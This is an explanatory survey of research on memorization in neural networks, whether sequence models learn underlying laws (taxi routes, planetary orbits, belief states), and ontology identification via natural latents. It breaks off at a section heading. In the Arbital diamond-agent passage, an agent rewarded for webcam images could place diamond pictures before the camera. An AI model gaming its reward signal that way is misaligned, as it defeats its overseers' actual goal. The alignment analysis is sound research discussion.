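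Their parameter count excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every subject, relation and object and grows with the number of facts in their experiments. The information in random facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, and a 32-bit parameter holds at most 32 bits, so the table must hold much of that information. The result is therefore compatible with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter if the table is included.

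How much of its capacity a model uses depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, which are small networks added to an existing language model, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the correct answers directly, while reinforcement learning rewards the model only when its own answer is right. Both methods reached about 95 percent accuracy on three-digit addition, but the adapters stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples under supervised fine-tuning and about 57 under reinforcement learning. When the researchers hid random two-digit codes in the training data for another task, adapters trained with supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the codes. Those trained with reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

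### Looking for memorized data in the weights

Bits per parameter do not show which parameters hold the memorized data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for them using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized example, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them destroys the stored answer. But different examples depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for all of them. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Averaged over many examples, the directions that hold memorized data should therefore be flat, and those that many examples share should be curved.

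They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Over about 20 million tokens, they recorded the inputs to certain weight matrices and the gradients on the output side. From these they found a set of input directions v and output directions u, and rewrote each matrix W as

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ,

where the number C_ij is the size of each component. A component's curvature is approximately λ_i μ_j, where λ_i measures the strength of the gradients along u_i and μ_j the strength of the inputs along v_j. In three of the later layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

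The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For famous historical quotations, which the team had not used to design the edit, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. The model also became worse at predicting other text, by about a quarter of a bit per token. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different tasks.

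| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78 percent for the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities.

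Merullo and colleagues say that the removed directions could contain either narrow, memorized patterns or precise machinery for calculation that is needed for few texts, so we can't conclude that the model had simply memorized its sums. Curvature sorts components by how widely they are used across the data. This can make a rarely needed rule of arithmetic look like a stored passage, or a frequently mentioned fact look like a general rule.

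Suppressing recitation may not require curvature. A simpler edit used no data and removed the components that contributed least to a weight matrix. It worked about as well on the same model but was less effective at suppressing quotations in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorized text, since further training may bring it back.

Their image experiment is a cleaner test, because the researchers knew which labels the network had to memorize. They trained a network on photographs with 10 percent of the labels randomized. Before the edit, the network gave the random label to 81.6 percent of the photographs with randomized labels and the correct label to 10.5 percent. The edit changed these figures to 3.5 and 66.5 percent, and raised accuracy on new photographs from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

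In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on small image networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training data. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the network classified real photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, no number of directions separated performance on the photographs from performance on the noise images.

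In a second experiment, the researchers changed 10 percent of the labels on real photographs. Separation across the whole network was good when they calculated curvature from only the correctly labelled examples, but poor when they included the mislabelled ones. Getting the best separation therefore requires already knowing which labels are correct.

### Common patterns first, rare facts later

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use the structure function to explain which facts a model of a given size stores. They treat the model as the first part of a two-part code and its loss on the training text as the second. If a fact takes 50 bits to store and saves 10 bits each time the text mentions it, storing it shortens the total code once the text mentions it more than five times. A small model therefore does best to use its bits for grammar, which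 helps with every sentence. As models get larger, they have room for common facts and then for rarer ones, until only noise remains, such as the choice between two ways of phrasing the same fact.

To turn this into scaling laws, they describe text as a series of sentences that each express one fact. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters, but the supply of facts never runs out. After n sentences about K different facts, the next sentence is about a new fact with probability

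(β + αK) / (n + β),

where α is between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. Otherwise the sentence repeats an old fact, and the more often a fact has come up, the more likely it is to come up again. This produces a few very common facts and a long list of rare ones.

For an ideal Bayesian learner, they prove that the avoidable loss per sentence after N sentences is at most about

A / N^(1−α) + B / N,

where A depends on the complexity of the facts and B on that of the grammar. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much text makes the grammar term a hundred times smaller but the fact term only ten times smaller. This suggests that a learner masters grammar first, although an upper bound cannot prove it.

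A second theorem relates avoidable loss to model size. If the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−1/α), the best possible model of C bits has an avoidable loss proportional to C^(1−1/α). When α is 0.5, doubling the capacity halves this loss. The remaining loss comes mostly from rare facts that don't fit in the model.

In experiments with invented biographies, the loss fell first for the people who appeared most often, and larger models learned about rarer people. Small models kept making up answers about people below a certain frequency, even after training on the correct facts many times. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed almost flat as model size increased, then dropped sharply at a critical size. The smooth scaling laws in this theory therefore come from the assumption that some facts are much more common than others.

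### Why an accurate learner may have to memorize

Storing a fact that appears only once does not shorten a two-part code, so the minimal model leaves it out. Feldman argues that, to predict well, a learner should often store it anyway.

Suppose a learner sorts photographs into classes such as birds and cars. Each class contains many smaller groups, such as a particular species seen from below, and most of these groups are rare. In a data set of n photographs, some groups appear exactly once. Remembering the label of such a photograph helps if its group makes up about one in n of all photographs, because the group is then likely to come up again, but it is almost useless if the group is far rarer. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases from a single example, so it has to memorize the useless labels to avoid losing the useful ones.

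Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises when it doesn't fit examples that are the only ones from their group. He considers n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are alone in their group, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets a tenth of them right, so its error is about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible error of about 15 percent.

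The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If the only photograph from a group has the wrong label, and nothing else in the data contradicts it, that label is still the learner's best guess. If the group has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that the leave-one-out score is high for both useful rare examples and mislabelled ones, so researchers cannot use it to decide which memorized examples to remove.

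Feldman cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any one example. On photographs of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.8 percent for the same kind of network without the protection. Some of this loss may come from the random noise that these methods also add during training. Feldman's theory depends on how much of the data consists of rare groups and how little other examples reveal about them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical data sets.

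The theorem from 2019 is about labels, but language models also store details that seem irrelevant to any prediction. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) study how much of this storage a learner can avoid. In one problem, each example is a list of d numbers, and the learner must distinguish members of an unknown cluster from background points. With one example of the cluster, any reasonably accurate learner must store on the order of d bits about that example, beyond what it learns about the cluster. With n examples, the minimum falls in proportion to 1/n. In another problem, it falls about fourfold with each additional example, so a few more examples of a rare case can remove most of the need to memorize.

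## Do sequence models learn the laws behind their data?

Measuring how much a model has memorized does not show whether the rest of what it learned is a law or a large collection of shortcuts that each work in a few situations. To tell these apart, researchers test whether the model's next step is correct, whether they can read the true state of the world from its internal activations, and whether it does well on new tasks that depend on the same law.

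A model can pass the next-step test without learning anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Reading states from activations requires a probe, usually a linear formula that turns activations into something like a location. A good fit shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Testing the model on new tasks comes closest to checking for what people want from a law, but a model can fail those tasks even if it has learned the law.

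### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction from statistical physics, defines what an ideal predictor must track. A causal state is the set of all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and that no other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well needs less memory. The causal state is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic of the past, defined for a random process instead of a single string.

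A simple example is a source with two hidden states, A and B. In A it tosses a fair coin, staying in A after a 0 and moving to B after a 1. In B it always outputs a 1 and returns to A. After the first 0, the 1s therefore come in runs of even length, and all that matters about the past for prediction is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. These two cases are the causal states. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so the entropy of the causal state is about 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this entropy the statistical complexity, which is zero for a fair coin.

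A model that always predicts a 1 never makes an illegal prediction here, even though it doesn't track the state. A table indexed by the last ten symbols identifies the state unless all ten are 1s, which happens one time in 32. Indexing by twelve symbols halves the failure rate but makes the table larger. A rule that flips one bit at every 1 and resets it at every 0 always identifies the state after the first 0.

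Before the first 0, an observer has only a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. The probability of A starts at 2/3. The source can emit a 1 first by starting in A and moving to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or by starting in B and moving to A, also with probability 1/3. These are equally likely, so after a first 1 the probability of A is 1/2. Each further 1 switches it between 1/2 and 2/3, until a 0 makes A certain.

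### Beliefs inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether small transformers represent an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state of the source that generated their training data. The sources had three to five hidden states. For one source, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear formula fitted to the network's 64 final activations reproduced this fractal, including on the 80 percent of the data not used for fitting. The fractal no longer appeared when the team shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

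Another source outputs two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about the source's state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. Keeping the extra information can help a network trained to predict next symbols, because a difference that doesn't affect the next symbol may affect a later one. The team had to combine activations from all the layers to find these beliefs.

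Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. They also noted that beliefs about something as complicated as language would need more dimensions than a network has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers a partial answer to the problem of dimensions. If text depended on ten suitably independent hidden variables with three values each, a single belief covering every combination would take 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs would take 20. Transformers learned separate beliefs when the variables were suitably independent, and early in training they did so even when the variables were not quite independent enough.

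Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a more realistic setting. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on this text, and a probe of it recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the current direction, which does not require knowing the ring. The better evidence that the network had learned the ring is that its average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle in the true order better than in any of the 2,519 other orders. The control networks' activations did not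 favour the true order.

Next-token training is not guaranteed to produce belief states. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer does not need to keep a compact summary of earlier tokens because it can look back at the tokens themselves. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that the theory of ideal prediction does not by itself predict how a network will handle sequences held out of training.

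### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, or random walks.

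Their two new measures test whether a model treats sequences as equivalent only when they lead to the same state. For compression, they take two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For distinction, they take two routes that lead to different states and check whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The true map scores 1 on both measures.

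| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when half the turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 97% |

The first model produced the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time when none of its turns were changed. Replacing 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent.

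The team also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding false streets only when a route could not otherwise fit. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, the team added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

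The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. The model trained on altered shortest paths was much larger and had 14 times as many training tokens as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it scored about the same. In the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games also did well on both measures, while one trained on tournament games did poorly.

### Does the model lack a map or lose its place?

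In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from the model's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. A probe also predicted the correct next intersection for 89 percent of legal moves at intersections it was not fitted on.

They then tested whether the model uses this map by subtracting the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection and adding the pattern for another one near the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move was correct for the new location in more than half the trials.

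According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal moves because it loses track of its position. Thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a small part of the activation space, so when the signal for the current position weakens, another intersection's pattern can take over. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which the training data almost never contained.

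They also found that the model can fail the compression test even when it has correctly located the intersection that two routes share. It located the shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they checked, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the shared intersection almost every time.

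This reply works for only one of the models. In the model trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7 percent of intersections to the same standard. Vafa and colleagues' figure of 91 percent is an average over positions along routes, so it may not reveal failures at rarely visited intersections. Even in the random-walk model, continually strengthening the correct position signal raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

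Changing the training also helps. Vafa and colleagues found a compression score of 0.50 and 74 percent valid routes when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and ordinary next-token training then gave 0.65 and 85 percent. The figures rose to 0.71 and 95 percent when the network also had to predict its own next internal state.

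### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion follows a short law, unlike the street layout of Manhattan, which is mostly a list of facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa et al. trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)),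 which does not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions.

Similar tests on Othello suggest that such networks instead tend to group together boards with the same legal next moves, which is often enough to predict a legal move. But Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model alongside its accurate map, so the grouping does not show that a network lacks the full state.

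### Did the orbits determine the law?

Missing information about mass does not explain all the failures. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so a network that sees only the orbit cannot work out the force. In the test on our solar system, however, the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law it implied, m₁ divided by e^r, was still wrong.

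A stronger objection is that the data did not distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's. The simulation left out the gravitational pull between planets, so each orbit was an ellipse. Knowing the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the length of its year is equivalent to knowing the planet's position, its velocity and the sun's mass. The two descriptions define the same causal states and predict the same future. A network that fits ellipses without representing force can therefore predict these data as well as one that uses Newton's laws.

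*From Kepler to Newton* reports that networks learn either description, depending on how many past positions they receive as input. The table shows how well linear probes recovered forces and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network given 100 positions made more accurate predictions but had a less accurate representation of force. Its predictions were better partly because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

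These experiments also changed how the network received its data. The networks in the table received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training, whereas the original model sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. A probe of the original model's representations of the bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In experiments on a simpler wave, adding more data gave diminishing returns with 7,000 bins, while using only 128 bins helped greatly.

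The two-position result is weaker evidence of discovery than it may seem, because the researchers chose two positions based on the known form of Newton's law. Subtracting straight-line motion from a planet's next position leaves a quantity nearly proportional to its acceleration, so a network that sees only two positions must compute something very close to the force to predict well. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for other physical systems. Models could not infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone, but they could learn the remaining physics once researchers built in general rules about how energy behaves.

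*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) also argues that testing a model by training it further can corrupt the learned physics that the test is supposed to reveal. The comparison with a predictor given the true masses and positions does not rule this out, because that predictor was not a transformer adapted from another task. But people often adapt trained models to new tasks, and a representation that does not survive adaptation is of limited use to them.

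The researchers also gave the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without further training. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor, but the researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Accurate prediction and compact laws

Causal states specify which pasts a predictor should group together, but not how it should compute the groups. For the source with runs of 1s, a program could use a rule that flips a single bit, or a list with a separate entry for every run length up to a million. Until a run exceeds a million, both programs make the same predictions, and a probe could read the correct state from either.

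Kepler's ellipses and the law of gravity are both compact descriptions of orbits, so the choice between them depends on which cases the description has to cover. Ellipses are enough to predict the paths of planets that do not affect one another, but a model needs the gravitational force to predict two heavy planets that pull each other off course.

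## Does separating structure from noise identify a model's concepts?

A researcher may know that a model has learned the right law for its data without knowing which part of the model represents a planet. Ontology identification means finding which parts of a learned model correspond to things people have concepts of, such as diamonds or dogs. It matters most when people want a machine to act on one of those things, because their instruction has to refer to something inside the model.

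### An agent that makes diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the agent predicts by Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions and outputs predictions, such as the bits from a webcam. The programmers know what the output bits mean, but nothing else in the program has an agreed meaning. Even if a program models every nearby atom in detail, there is no general rule for extracting the number of diamonds from it. Accurate predictions don't help, which is Wyeth's Prequential Problem again. Rewarding the agent for webcam images of diamonds also fails, because the agent could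 put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

The programmers could instead allow only hypotheses in a format they can read. Suppose every hypothesis is a simulation of atoms as physicists understood them in 1900, with each carbon atom written as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, the agent counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. But the real world follows quantum physics, which no simulation in this format represents directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of old-fashioned atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

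A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that no candidate formula for it is known. As part of this step, an agent that learns about neutrons also has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon.

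According to Arbital, the problem should arise long before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think at different levels of detail, about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any of these levels. An instruction written for the old representation would then no longer refer to anything.

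### Several codes for one dog video

Algorithmic statistics seems well suited to this problem because one data set can have two-part codes at several levels of detail. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed using it in comments on Q Home's LessWrong post *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025). Q Home wanted a measure of complexity for models and a way to find the same object, such as a diamond, in two different models. Gietelink Oldenziel first suggested the structure function, then argued that algorithmic statistics could also connect the models, because two codes can describe different sets that both contain the data.

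Gietelink Oldenziel mentioned mixtures of Gaussians, which are sums of bell curves, as a source of simple examples. Suppose a million measurements seem to form two clusters, but one is really two clusters that nearly overlap. A model with two bell curves and a model with three both describe the data, and the structure function drops steeply at each. We might hope to match the wide curve in the coarse model with the pair of curves in the finer one.

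Q Home replied with the example of a very long video about dogs. Algorithmic statistics gives programs that generate sets of videos, and one of these programs might be a model of atomic physics. The most dog-like things in that model are stable clouds of atoms, but the structure function does not help find those clouds. Q Home added that a measure of similarity between videos would not help either.

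The definitions support this objection. The structure function depends only on a set's size and the length of the shortest program that lists the set. If one program generates a set of videos by tracking dogs, and another generates the same set by tracking atoms, the theory treats them as one model. In the bell-curve example, we could match the parts only because we had already chosen to write both models as lists of curves. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a very good question but had no time to answer it in detail, and linked to work on measuring similarity.

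Q Home's own solution is to restrict the programs' internal structure. A simple program can describe dog-shaped patches of pixels that move smoothly, rarely jump and have few parts. Q Home argues that if people value the physical objects behind those patches, some program with a very similar internal structure must describe the objects. It adds that finding the dog in that program would be trivial. The argument relies on the claim that people care only about things they could in principle easily understand or influence.

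Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that this assumes a single scale of simplicity shared by people and machines. Something simple in a machine's internal representation may be complicated in a person's. Q Home replied that there are several scales, but that people and machines share all of them. The invariance of Kolmogorov complexity only weakly supports this reply, because switching languages can change description lengths by hundreds of bits, which may be more than the length of a concept's description. Q Home has not formalized the proposal and does not know how to apply it directly to neural networks.

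### Do trees and people count as noise?

The simplest adequate model may not contain the concept we want to find in its program. This possibility came up in a dispute about the work of Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher who wants to build a readable model of the world by compressing a large and varied data set. The plan, set out in *Research Agenda* (2025), assumes that the shortest description of the world has levels. Each level would hold the information that the parts below it share, so that no information appears twice.

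Ruthenis defended this assumption in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (2025), arguing that if the history of organisms or economies follows simple rules of its own, one can describe that history first and then add corrections for the details. A commenter objected that simple laws of physics and a starting state already generate the whole history, so describing the higher levels saves nothing. Ruthenis agreed after trying several answers.

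The commenter then asked why Ruthenis used Kolmogorov complexity rather than the minimal sufficient statistic, which leaves out noise. If the laws are simple and the starting state has no structure, this statistic would contain only the laws.

Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits and the starting state is a billion random bits. The set of all histories that the laws allow is a model of about 1,000 bits, which leaves a billion bits of noise. Now suppose a particular tree grows in only one of every 2^5,000 of these histories. Adding the tree to the model removes 5,000 bits of noise. But describing the tree takes at least about 5,000 bits, since a shorter description would compress a starting state that cannot be compressed. At best the two models tie, and the rule of choosing the simplest one leaves the tree and every person in the noise. General facts about trees don't appear as a separate part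 of the model either, because they follow from the laws for nearly every starting state.

One reply is that noise enters over time. Ruthenis later argued that if a state consists of numbers with infinitely many digits, digits further along start to matter as time passes. For example, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits knows nothing about the state 20 steps later, and predicting a million steps takes about a million digits. Ruthenis suggested that a later high-level pattern might specify some of those digits more briefly than listing them would.

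But if the digits are random, the argument about the tree applies to them too, and describing any later pattern takes at least as many bits as the pattern saves. Ruthenis's reply works only if the digits have some hidden regularity. Ruthenis argued that they might, because we should expect to find ourselves in a history with a simple description. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with how simple the fundamental laws seem to be.

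The commenter had also suggested that high-level patterns may be common because they survive noise. In a magnet of 1,000 atoms that each point up or down, with 100 pointing against the rest, the tendency to align is a regularity that belongs in the model, unless more basic laws already imply it. But adding the majority's direction to the model takes one bit and removes one bit of noise, so the direction counts as noise even though it persists and helps predict every atom.

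A better reply is that learners have limited computing power. Only a learner with enormous computing power could work out from the laws of physics that trees have roots and grow slowly. Any other learner needs those facts in its program, and epiplexity counts them as structure. The commenter mentioned memory limits for a similar reason. The model then includes general knowledge about trees again, along with facts about individual trees that come up often enough in the data. But which concepts it includes depends on the computing budget, and the result is still one long program with no label on the part that represents trees.

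### Information that several parts share

A measure of total code length treats the direction of the magnet like any other bit. But we can tell the direction from any large piece of the magnet, whereas we can tell the state of a single atom only from that atom. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) builds a theory of concepts on this kind of repetition.

They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable Λ can be calculated from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when Λ satisfies two conditions:

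- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, the entropy of Λ given X₁, and also given X₂, is at most some small ε.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and once it is known, measuring the molecules in one region gives no further information about those in the other. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls but is not redundant, because one roll is not enough to determine the bias.

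The magnet's direction passes both tests. Suppose each atom independently points against the common direction one time in ten. The two halves of the magnet are then independent given the direction, and most of the 500 atoms in either half almost always point in that direction. So the direction is a natural latent, although the minimal sufficient statistic leaves it in the noise.

The exact case has a short proof. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, because the theory requires both learners to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are therefore independent, and any value calculated from X₁ is independent of any value calculated from X₂. Alice's Λ can be calculated from either one with the same result, so it must be independent of itself. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ has only one possible value for each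 value of Bob's variable, which means that Bob's variable determines Λ.

For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This trivially satisfies mediation, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, she must be able to calculate Λ from X₁ and, by the same reasoning, from X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Most useful natural latents are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, that someone flips in two batches of 1,000. The batches disagree about which side has the majority only about 2 percent of the time. Any model that explains the connection between the batches must therefore come close to determining which side has the majority.

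Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from each observation separately and accounts for everything the two have in common. Alice and Bob must also agree in advance on what X₁ and X₂ are. It is easy to choose two halves of a magnet, but a learner given raw video has to find the dog before it can compare two views of it.

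### Two Solomonoff inductors and a drink

Wentworth and Lorell apply the idea to program lengths in an earlier post, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. In their example, a customer points to an unfamiliar drink and says "One of those, please," and the bartender brings another glass of the same kind. Both are ideal Solomonoff learners, and the puzzle is how they can agree, after one example, on what counts as the same kind.

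Let the strings x₁, …, xₙ describe n glasses. A fixed computer must produce each xᵢ from a shared string Λ and a separate string φᵢ. Mediation now requires Λ and all the φᵢ together to be nearly the shortest description of all the glasses. Redundancy requires Λ and some string φᵢ together to be nearly the shortest description of each glass by itself. The two conditions may use different φᵢ.

Suppose a drink's recipe takes 1,000 bits and each glass adds 200 bits of random detail, such as the positions of the bubbles. The table compares four choices of Λ for three glasses.

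| Shared string Λ | Bits for all three glasses | Bits for the second glass alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Half the recipe | 2,600 | 1,200 |
| The recipe | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| The recipe and the first glass's bubbles | 1,600 | 1,400 |

Only the recipe gives the lowest number in both columns. A stored copy ties with the true law when there is only one string. With several strings, storing one glass's bubbles in the shared part means that every other glass needs a longer description when described alone.

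If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can compute either string from the other, up to the tolerance in the conditions and logarithmic terms. To handle several kinds of drink, they look for a way to group the glasses so that those in the same group share a Λ and different groups share no information. Only one grouping can work, because any two glasses that share information must be in the same group.

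Real beer and wine have much in common, such as being liquids in glasses. The post deals with this by measuring description lengths relative to background knowledge both learners already have. It also assumes the learners agree on which parts of the world are individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their most egregious simplification. A reviewer pointed out that the post did not prove that any such strings exist, and suggested feeding random inputs to a fixed, complex total function, as the recipe example does. The reviewer saw a connection to sophistication, which also describes data as a function applied to an input.

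The theorem would be useful for the diamond-making agent if the programmers and the agent could both describe the same collection of diamonds nearly as briefly as possible. A short program could then translate between their descriptions of what the diamonds have in common. But that program may take far too long to run, and no program can confirm that a description is nearly the shortest.

### Comparing whole world models

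The proof about the two drinkers uses graphs in which each string depends on others. The algorithmic Markov condition gives such a graph its meaning. Suppose a is an old text, b and c are two translations of it, and d is an edition compiled from both translations. The graph a → b, a → c, b → d, c → d is correct if, up to small terms,

K(a, b, c, d) = K(a) + K(b | a) + K(c | a) + K(d | b, c).

The graph then shows the best order for computing the strings, since knowing the original helps with the translations and the edition depends only on the translations.

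This condition also starts with a given set of strings. It does not explain why people have concepts of a strawberry and a table but not of half a strawberry combined with half a table. A recent generalization compares whole world models instead of strings. Each model is a function from observations to predictions or actions, and the graph breaks these functions into smaller ones that several models may share.

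Suppose two learners' models take 5,000 and 6,000 bits to describe separately, but only 8,000 bits together. A graph could account for the 3,000-bit saving with one shared function of 3,000 bits that turns images into beliefs about strawberries. Two further functions, of 2,000 and 3,000 bits, would then turn those beliefs into each learner's predictions. The shared function is a candidate for a common concept, even though nobody told either learner which concepts to use.

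A saving of 3,000 bits may not come from a single function. Even if it does, that function could detect edges or do arithmetic rather than recognize strawberries. The method also describes only the two models' behavior, using the shortest programs that reproduce it. A trained network might make the same predictions without computing the shared function, so a researcher could know the function exactly and still not find it in the network.

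### Finding gliders

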